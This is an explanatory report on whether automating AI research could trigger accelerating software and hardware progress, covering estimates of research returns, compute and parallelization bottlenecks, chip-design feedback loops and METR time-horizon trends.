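If software quality and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and propose statistical methods that make better use of detailed data.

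One program they studied was Stockfish, a chess program that developers have updated frequently since 2013. They counted a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the program's speed adds roughly that many points. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, too low for progress to accelerate. Forethought lists their central estimates for other kinds of software: 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

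*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table lists the estimates that have both a central figure and a range, including Tadepalli's for the efficiency of running AI models.

| Software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
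|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The chess estimate has the best data, because Elo ratings show how Stockfish improved from one version to the next, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each of their fields. But improving a chess program may be a poor guide to improving language models.

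Counting papers also misses research that one field borrows from another. Language models, for instance, use "residual connections", which owe much to work on image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Since then, the efficiency of training language models has tripled each year, while OpenAI's staff has grown 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power 3.7-fold. If only staff count as research effort, r is about 1.3. If computing power counts for two-thirds of the effort, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true values may be higher.

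When effort and quality rise together, it is also hard to tell how much one depends on the other. Erdil and colleagues found that research effort and productivity in the United States were so closely correlated that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data couldn't even establish that more research had raised productivity. Estimates of r therefore depend on the assumption that effort caused the progress, which is reasonable but hard to confirm from the same data.

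Chan and colleagues used the averages from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, only a few months longer.

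The larger doubt is whether r would stay the same on fixed hardware. All these records come from a time when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the apparent progress in algorithms depended on that growth, so r may be lower without it. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main stage of training, and including them could raise r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about an even chance that the software feedback loop alone would produce accelerating progress if people did nothing to slow it down. This is a judgement, but it fairly summarises estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1.

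### Tasks that resist automation

Jones's equation treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also leaves out the period when AI can do some research tasks but not others.

Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

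If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and the human researchers all move to the remaining 10%. If every task is indispensable, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however many AI workers there are. If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others, the limit is higher, about 370 times at Tadepalli's central value for how well one task can substitute for another. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same computing power has to cover all of it, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

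Each condition has its own version of r, which has to exceed 1. To calculate r for efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Because these rates compound, the calculation uses their logarithms, 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and counts only the 46% of its growth that came from software. To work out how much research a longer time horizon automates, Tadepalli uses the time skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

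Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Both conditions held in 49% of them, which in this model means an intelligence explosion. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for noisy, historical data.

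These results suggest that hard-to-automate tasks are less of an obstacle than slow gains in efficiency. But the 96 tasks may not be typical of AI research. Choosing a promising direction, for example, is harder to time and score than fixing a program, and AI might take much longer to learn it. Chan and colleagues note that no good data exist on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow progress.

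Efficiency growth is also very uncertain. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, whereas 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Dividing other estimates of algorithmic progress by the same growth in staff gives values of r from about 0.1 to about 2.1. The lowest value uses only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, and the highest uses a sixfold gain each year. The lowest is probably too pessimistic for research on fixed hardware.

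The loop in which AI speeds up AI research probably can't sustain itself today, because people still do too much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and roughly estimates the actual rise at 9%.

### Experiments that need computing power

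Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If hardware is fixed, that computing power could seriously limit progress, because better software increases the number of researchers but not the number of chips on which they test their ideas.

How much a shortage of computing power slows AI research depends on whether researchers can make up for it by thinking harder, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means extra thinking is a good enough substitute for computing power that an r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage eventually holds research back, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves.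 Even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The elasticity estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

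Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

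The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has better data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that small experiments don't show what works at large scale.

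One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a fixed level of capability, each doubling of training efficiency lets them run twice as many on the same chips. But they can't run more experiments if they have to test ideas on models as advanced as the latest one, because the latest model still takes as much computing power as before. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might learn to do it better. But small tests can miss algorithms that work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues warned.

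The answer changes even in an intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1 and computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort. Extra researchers are then only a third as effective as r suggests. Ho and Whitfill point out that this would bring all their estimates below 1, with the one for language models falling from 1.89 to 0.63. Forethought makes a smaller adjustment. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, it considers 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for experiments.

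A hardware shortage that prevents endless acceleration might still allow a very large jump in speed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. If software now doubles in quality every six months, it would then double about every six days, at least until ideas became harder to find.

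### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time. By that equation, as long as λ is above zero, enough researchers could double the quality of any technology in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. However many engineers they hire, someone has to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times, and some of these steps can't start until others have finished.

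AI research has similar limits. In every experiment, some calculations depend on earlier ones, so adding chips lets researchers run more experiments but doesn't always make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools that let them work in parallel.

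If r is above 1, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the tools improve at least as quickly as the supply of researchers grows, an explosion happens just as Jones's equation predicts.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

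We can't tell from past growth rates which outcome to expect. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the other limit has had little visible effect on past growth. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their code and results. Trammell expects this to allow a large, one-time increase in the number that can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could reduce this problem by training AI researchers to think differently from one another.

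Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. The objection mainly affects its timing. To test how much, researchers could give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and deadline, and see when adding agents stops helping.

### How long it takes to train a model

Training the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement required a new training run, progress could still be fast, but the minimum time between generations would rule out singular growth.

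Developers can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model after its main training or by giving it better tools. They can also shorten the training itself. Forethought argues that better algorithms have repeatedly made training more efficient, so runs could keep getting shorter as the research speeds up. Five doublings of efficiency, for example, could cut a three-month run to about three days.

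But developers can't use the same gain twice. If they use all five doublings to shorten the run, the new model is no more capable than one that took three months before, and if they use them all to train a more capable model, the run still takes three months. The derivation of r leaves out this choice because it assumes every improvement is available to the researchers at once. Splitting the gains between speed and capability would weaken the feedback loop but might not stop it. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would limit progress, and it is unclear how much progress developers can make by improving models they have already trained.

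### What happens if r is below 1

If r is below 1, fully automated research on fixed hardware slows down, but software may improve a great deal first. Forethought gives an example where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software quality takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year, but improves only about fourfold in the second year.

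If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last. If the first took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and progress would keep accelerating until something reduced r. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect some limit to do so eventually, but knowing that r is above 1 today isn't enough to predict when.

How far progress goes in the first few years also depends on how much research speeds up when AI automates it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses speedups from twofold to 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. If software now doubles in quality every six months, the first doubling after automation would take between six days and three months. With an r of 0.7, a thousandfold improvement would take about thirteen years with a twofold speedup, a little over three years with an eightfold speedup, and ten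 months with a 32-fold speedup.

However, the fast end of the range is hard to reconcile with three-month training runs. If software doubled every six days, it would double about fifteen times before a single run finished, so nearly all the early gains would have to come from improvements that don't require training a large model from scratch.

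## Whether AI can speed up progress in hardware

A software explosion would run on chips that already exist. If AI could also design and build better chips, something like Moore's law would help drive the singularity as well as being evidence of when to expect it. The simplest argument of this kind assumes only that computers keep getting faster and that their designers are programs running on those computers.

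### Designers who run on their own chips

On a mailing list in November 1996, Hanson doubted that smarter beings would improve themselves ever faster. He thought each improvement might be so much harder than the last that even a smarter being would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that greater intelligence wasn't necessary, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

In a speed explosion, each doubling of computing speed takes two years of work by AI designers. The designers run on the newest chips, so they work twice as fast after each doubling. The doublings therefore take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, and never add up to more than four years. Computers would be about a thousand times as fast after ten doublings, about a day and a half before the four years were up.

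Chalmers combines this with an intelligence explosion. Infinitely many two-year rounds of work would still fit into the same four years if each round also made the designers 10% more intelligent. Intelligence would therefore exceed a hundred times the human level within that time, after 49 generations, even though the gain per generation never rose above 10%. Faster hardware would supply the speed that Good's argument leaves out.

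Yudkowsky thought that fast enough designers could make up for any increase in a task's difficulty. But improving chips may also get harder, so Hanson's doubt applies there too. Suppose the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes g times as much work as the one before. The designers work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last. If g is below 2, an endless series of doublings takes a total of 4/(2 − g) years.

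| Work for each doubling compared with the one before (g) | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | When speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% shorter | 4 years |
| 14% more | 43% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 31% more | 34% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 50% more | 25% shorter | 8 years |
| 90% more | 5% shorter | 40 years |
| Twice as much | The same | Never; growth is exponential |
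| Three times as much | 50% longer | Never; growth slows down |

The 14% is the main estimate for Moore's law from Bloom and colleagues' data, and the 31% is based on Intel and AMD alone. Judging by the data up to 2014, the rising difficulty of chip research would hardly have delayed a speed explosion.

More recent figures are much less favourable. Under TSMC's plans, the density of its best chips will take more than ten years to double. If research effort is still growing at 6.8% a year, it also doubles in about ten years, which makes g roughly 2. A speed explosion that depended on density alone would then be on the borderline between exponential and faster growth. Even if g were still 1.14, a first doubling that took ten years would put the limit 23 years away.

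### Solomonoff's growing population of researchers

Writers usually credit this series to Solomonoff, but his equations describe something else. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a growing number of artificial computer scientists, all thinking at the same speed. With c for the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys, the equations are:

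dc/dt = sx

d(log x)/dt = kc

Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, the community grows in proportion to spending on computers, s, and to what each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose k so that the original human community, working alone, would double price-performance every four years.

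As computers get cheaper, the same budget buys more artificial researchers each year, who in turn make prices fall faster. In Solomonoff's model, the size of the community becomes infinite at a fixed date even if spending never rises. If each year's budget could buy an artificial community as large as the human one at the starting price (s = 1), this takes 4.5 years. It takes 11 years if s is 0.1 and 21.4 years if s is 0.01. (Solomonoff's printed figures are all about 0.1 years higher.) Spending a hundred times less makes the process less than five times as long.

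Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after forty years. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the "infinity point" about eleven years later. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down, but thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. The equations don't reach a hundredfold until about six weeks before the infinity, so his forecast depends on them holding for nearly the whole period. He admitted that extending the trend beyond the technologies then in sight was a matter of faith based on past performance.

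Clock speeds have been roughly flat for twenty years, which is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's version of the argument because it requires designers to think faster. Solomonoff's version needs only cheaper computing power, which AI chips have continued to provide. However, doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles what they achieve, partly because they duplicate more of one another's work. Making researchers think faster doesn't add to this duplication.

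Solomonoff's equations leave out duplicated work and the rising difficulty of research. If we add them, growth on a constant budget becomes singular when λ is greater than β, the same condition as for software. The history of chips gives a β of about 0.2, so growth would still be singular with a λ of 0.75. In an afterthought, Solomonoff suggested that λ might exceed 1, because the parts of one large machine could share their ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to explain theirs by talking.

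### Why Moore's law need not be exponential

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. This gives an ordinary Moore's law when people produce knowledge at a steady pace, and a singularity when computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec found that the argument also works with much slower progress than Moore's law.

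Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that computing speed rises exponentially with knowledge, because new discoveries often replace old ones instead of multiplying their benefits. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised that his model still produced a singularity when speed rose only with the square of knowledge. The singularity disappeared when speed rose in direct proportion to knowledge.

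Suppose each generation of chips takes two years of design work, and the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times. With human designers, the gain from one generation to the next falls from 300% to 125% and then 78%, so progress slows in percentage terms. If the designers are AIs running on the latest chips, the second generation still takes two years, but the third takes six months and the fourth less than three months, and infinitely many generations would take a total of about 3.3 years.

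Now suppose the second generation is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on. The rounds of design still get shorter, but their total length has no limit, and computer speed grows exponentially. Computers become a thousand times as fast as the first generation after about fifteen years.

The threshold is the same as before. If speed rises with the square of accumulated work, that work must grow 1.41 times for speed to double, which is below the threshold of 2. If speed rises in proportion to accumulated work, the work must exactly double. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out that any power above 1 is enough for a singularity, though a power only slightly above 1 puts it far in the future. With a power of 1.01, it takes a hundred times as long as with a power of 2.

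Even an explosion in hardware doesn't require earlier progress to have been accelerating. It requires further research to keep improving chips enough, which could happen even if human engineers had been improving them by a smaller percentage every year.

### What the speed explosion leaves out

Kurzweil and others have pointed out that engineers already use computers to design computers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, argues that this feedback loop is very weak. He would expect the time per doubling to rise from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and to fall to perhaps seventeen if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future. A commenter objected that modern chips are too complicated to design without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together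 for little money compared with its other spending, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new technologies might be harder.

If the engineers were AIs running on the chips they design, faster chips would speed up their work. Chips six doublings faster would let them work 64 times as fast. If a chip technology reached its limits, a search for a replacement that would have taken them ten years at their original speed would take about eight weeks. This assumes that a replacement exists and that only the engineers' thinking speed limits the search.

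Yudkowsky points out that the calculation also assumes that the factories, the robots that handle materials, and the customers and investors who pay for the chips all speed up along with the engineers. The chips must run each mind faster, not just run more minds, and they must not reach physical limits. By 2008 he considered the scenario unrealistic and called Moore's law "a red herring". He also thought the scenario missed the most important part of an intelligence explosion, which is better minds rather than faster ones.

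The factories are the hardest to speed up. By the tenth doubling in Yudkowsky's series, the designers would have to replace the world's fastest chips in a day and a half. Suppose instead that manufacturing and physical tests take six months of every doubling, and that faster thinking shortens only the other 18 months, halving them each time. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, approaching six months. Any minimum time per doubling rules out a singularity, but computers still become a thousand times as fast in about eight years, less than half the twenty years Moore's law would need.

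*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that Moore's law has required growing amounts of capital as well as labour. Using AI to design hardware might cost very little, but someone would have to pay to build new factories or refit old ones at a rapidly increasing rate. A company that expected to replace its equipment in a month might not get its money back.

### Three feedback loops with different delays

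Forethought describes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print circuits), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do everything needed to make more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

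| Loop | Main delays | Chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, but much less to improve an existing one | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many months to print the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy collected on Earth |

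Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at 75% if the first two loops worked together and 90% if all three did. These are rough judgements that leave out laws, wars and deliberate attempts to slow AI down. The room for improvement is very uncertain. For chip technology, only a hundredfold of the millionfold improvement is available within the current way of making chips. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer must use to erase a piece of information. A hundredfold improvement is fewer than seven doublings, so a speed explosion on today's kind of chip would soon end.

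The loop in which robots build more robots and factories has the longest delays, but it also has the best chance of making progress accelerate. It depends least on new ideas, whereas better software depends entirely on finding further improvements. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is enough for exponential growth, and any improvement to the robots makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

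For chip technology, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of total inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of price-performance. They reduce r to 3 because AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume is 60% of the inputs. They then double it to 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable AI as well as run more of it. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries have already been made, and allow for a further reduction because experts think the present technology is near its limits.

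The adjustments are rough, but r could fall far below 4 and still exceed 1. It may have done so for transistor density, if research effort has kept growing as it used to. The price-performance of AI chips is a better measure of how many AI researchers can run on a given budget. It is still improving quickly, though designers can't repeat some of the recent gains indefinitely.

The hardware loops have long delays even when the design work is quick. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that printing enough chips to replace all existing AI chips would take about a year, because Nvidia's sales of AI chips have been doubling about once a year. A developer could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner by devoting a larger share of them to it.

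Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies can observe their own employees doing it. Chip research would be harder to automate. Its tasks are more varied, testing an idea often requires a physical experiment, and much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices. Chip production would probably come last because it needs advanced robots.

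The loops could therefore combine in several ways. If neither software nor chip research were enough to speed up progress, it might at first be no faster than in 2020–2024 and accelerate only as robots built more factories. Alternatively, software might quickly improve a thousandfold and then slow down, with a long wait before better hardware sped up progress again. Or software might quickly improve a millionfold or more, producing AI good enough to cut the delays in making chips, so that the hardware loops began driving progress before anyone noticed a slowdown. Only this last case resembles the sudden explosion that people usually associate with Good's argument.

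### How much research AI would have to automate

Progress might accelerate before AI does all the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several research fields in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their model, growth becomes super-exponential, which they call explosive, if the feedback between fields and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

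The simplest case considers only hardware research, with AI doing a share f of it. If better chips double the amount of AI labour, total research effort rises by a factor of 2^f. Because research has become harder, the next doubling of chip quality needs 2^β times as much effort to take as long as the last one. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last if f is greater than β. If β is 0.2, AI must do more than 20% of the research for this to happen.

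Better software also increases the amount of AI labour, so automating both kinds of research lowers the threshold. The two contributions add up, and growth is explosive if:

f/β (software) + f/β (hardware) > 1

If β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, the left-hand side is f + 5f, or 6f, which exceeds 1 when AI does more than a sixth (about 17%) of the research. If AI automates the same share of work throughout the economy, the threshold falls to 13%, because higher output pays for more computers and more research.

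Because the contributions add, two loops can together make progress accelerate even when neither could alone. With full automation, each contribution is 1/β, which equals r when λ is 1. If r were 0.8 for software and 0.5 for hardware, neither loop would be enough by itself, but their total of 1.3 would be.

In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Even this little hardware automation makes a difference because software alone contributes 1 to the formula, exactly the borderline for a singularity, and hardware adds 0.05 divided by 0.2, or 0.25.

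These low thresholds depend heavily on the β of 0.2, which describes chip research between 1971 and 2014. If β for hardware had risen to 1, AI would have to do more than half of all software and hardware research to cross the threshold, and hardware research alone could reach the threshold but not cross it. Just above the threshold, each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last, so growth may not be fast yet.

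### Bottlenecks in the remaining research

The thresholds assume that there are no bottlenecks, meaning that extra work on the automated tasks can make up for slow work on the rest without limit. If AI does 20% of the research, a thousand times as much AI labour makes total research effort about four times as large (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4), and a million times as much makes it about sixteen times as large, even though people still do the other 80% at the same pace.

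Charles Jones, whose equation for research these models use, has long argued that this is too optimistic. He calls the tasks that improve least "weak links", because they most limit a process that needs every task. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half instead of 1, an infinite amount of AI labour on 20% of the tasks raises total research effort by only 25%, and better chips give research no further help after that. In a model that Jones built with Christopher Tonetti, automation accelerates economic growth, but weak links spread the acceleration over many decades.

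Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. With an elasticity of one half, research effort can rise at most twofold when AI does half the tasks, tenfold when it does 90% and a hundredfold when it does 99%. Research can keep speeding up as long as AI's share of the tasks keeps rising towards 100%.

The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly AI will learn the hardest tasks. The slow spread of earlier kinds of automation supports Jones's view. AI has been taking over software tasks much faster, but hardware research includes physical work, and fast progress in programming is weak evidence that AI will learn that work quickly. Either way, reaching figures such as 13% or 20% would not be enough to start an explosion, which would also depend on what happened to the rest of the work.

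### What AI does in chip design today

AI already does some of the work of designing chips. Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, places the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. It learned by trial and error, with each finished layout scored on how long and how crowded its wiring was. Its developers reported in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that take engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its TPU chips, and on the sixth generation its layouts needed about 6% less wiring than those of human experts.

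Researchers outside Google disputed how much of an advance AlphaChip was. In their tests, older optimisation methods and commercial software often did better. AlphaChip's developers replied that these tests left out its training on earlier chips and gave it too little computing power. AlphaChip is useful to Google either way, but shortening the wiring by a few per cent is a small gain compared with doubling performance.

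Language models have since begun to change the circuits themselves. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test changes to code, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google adopted the change for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this completes a feedback loop, though a very weak one.

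AI has made some chip-design tasks much faster. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI system now does it overnight on one processor. He also said that AI was still a long way from designing a whole chip without people. Investors are betting that it will eventually do so. In January 2026 Ricursive Intelligence, a company founded by two of AlphaChip's creators, raised $300 million to have AI design the chips that better AI will run on.

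All these examples concern design, the part of the hardware loop that AI can speed up most easily, because software can check a circuit without anyone building it. The manufacturing process that Nvidia adapts its circuits to takes years to develop, and that work depends on experiments with materials and machines. If AI speeds up only design, chips will make better use of the transistors available, but the transistors themselves won't improve any faster.

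## Whether AI progress is speeding up now

AI is probably improving faster than it used to on programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, as it should be if AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and now doubles in less than four, and one leading company appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. It is less clear how much of the change comes from AI's help with research, or whether progress has also sped up on work that is hard to score.

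### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

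A time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth in a year |
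|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023, the figure Tadepalli uses | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The first figure comes from METR (2026), which revised its set of tasks in January and got the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. The latest comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the record much better than a hyperbola, so growth showed no sign then of heading towards infinity. The shorter doubling times since then suggest that the percentage growth rate has risen.

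The speedup within the past two years is less certain than it appears in the table. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months, which is hardly faster than the rate from 2023. This estimate is rough because it uses only two endpoints, and METR's tasks changed between them.

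### Where the method strains

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, took that result as a sign that progress was well ahead of a January forecast, which had put the longest time horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year. In November, METR found a time horizon of 27 hours on new and harder tasks, which is close to that forecast. A surprising result from one model is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed, especially near the limit of what the tasks can measure.

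The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error wouldn't affect the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount. METR would have underestimated the growth rate if it had given the harder tasks to more able people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

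The same percentage rise in a time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. The leading models had passed this easy range by March 2025. Allowing for this makes the earlier progress look slower, which strengthens the case that progress has since sped up.

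How quickly time horizons grow also depends on how the AI is allowed to work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Under that condition, the time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019 and is only about three minutes for models like GPT-5.5. The much faster growth on METR's tasks must be due in large part to models reasoning at length, using tools and checking their results.

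### Looking for a change of slope

Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests into one scale. It estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Steady progress appears as a straight line on this scale, so an acceleration should make the line steeper.

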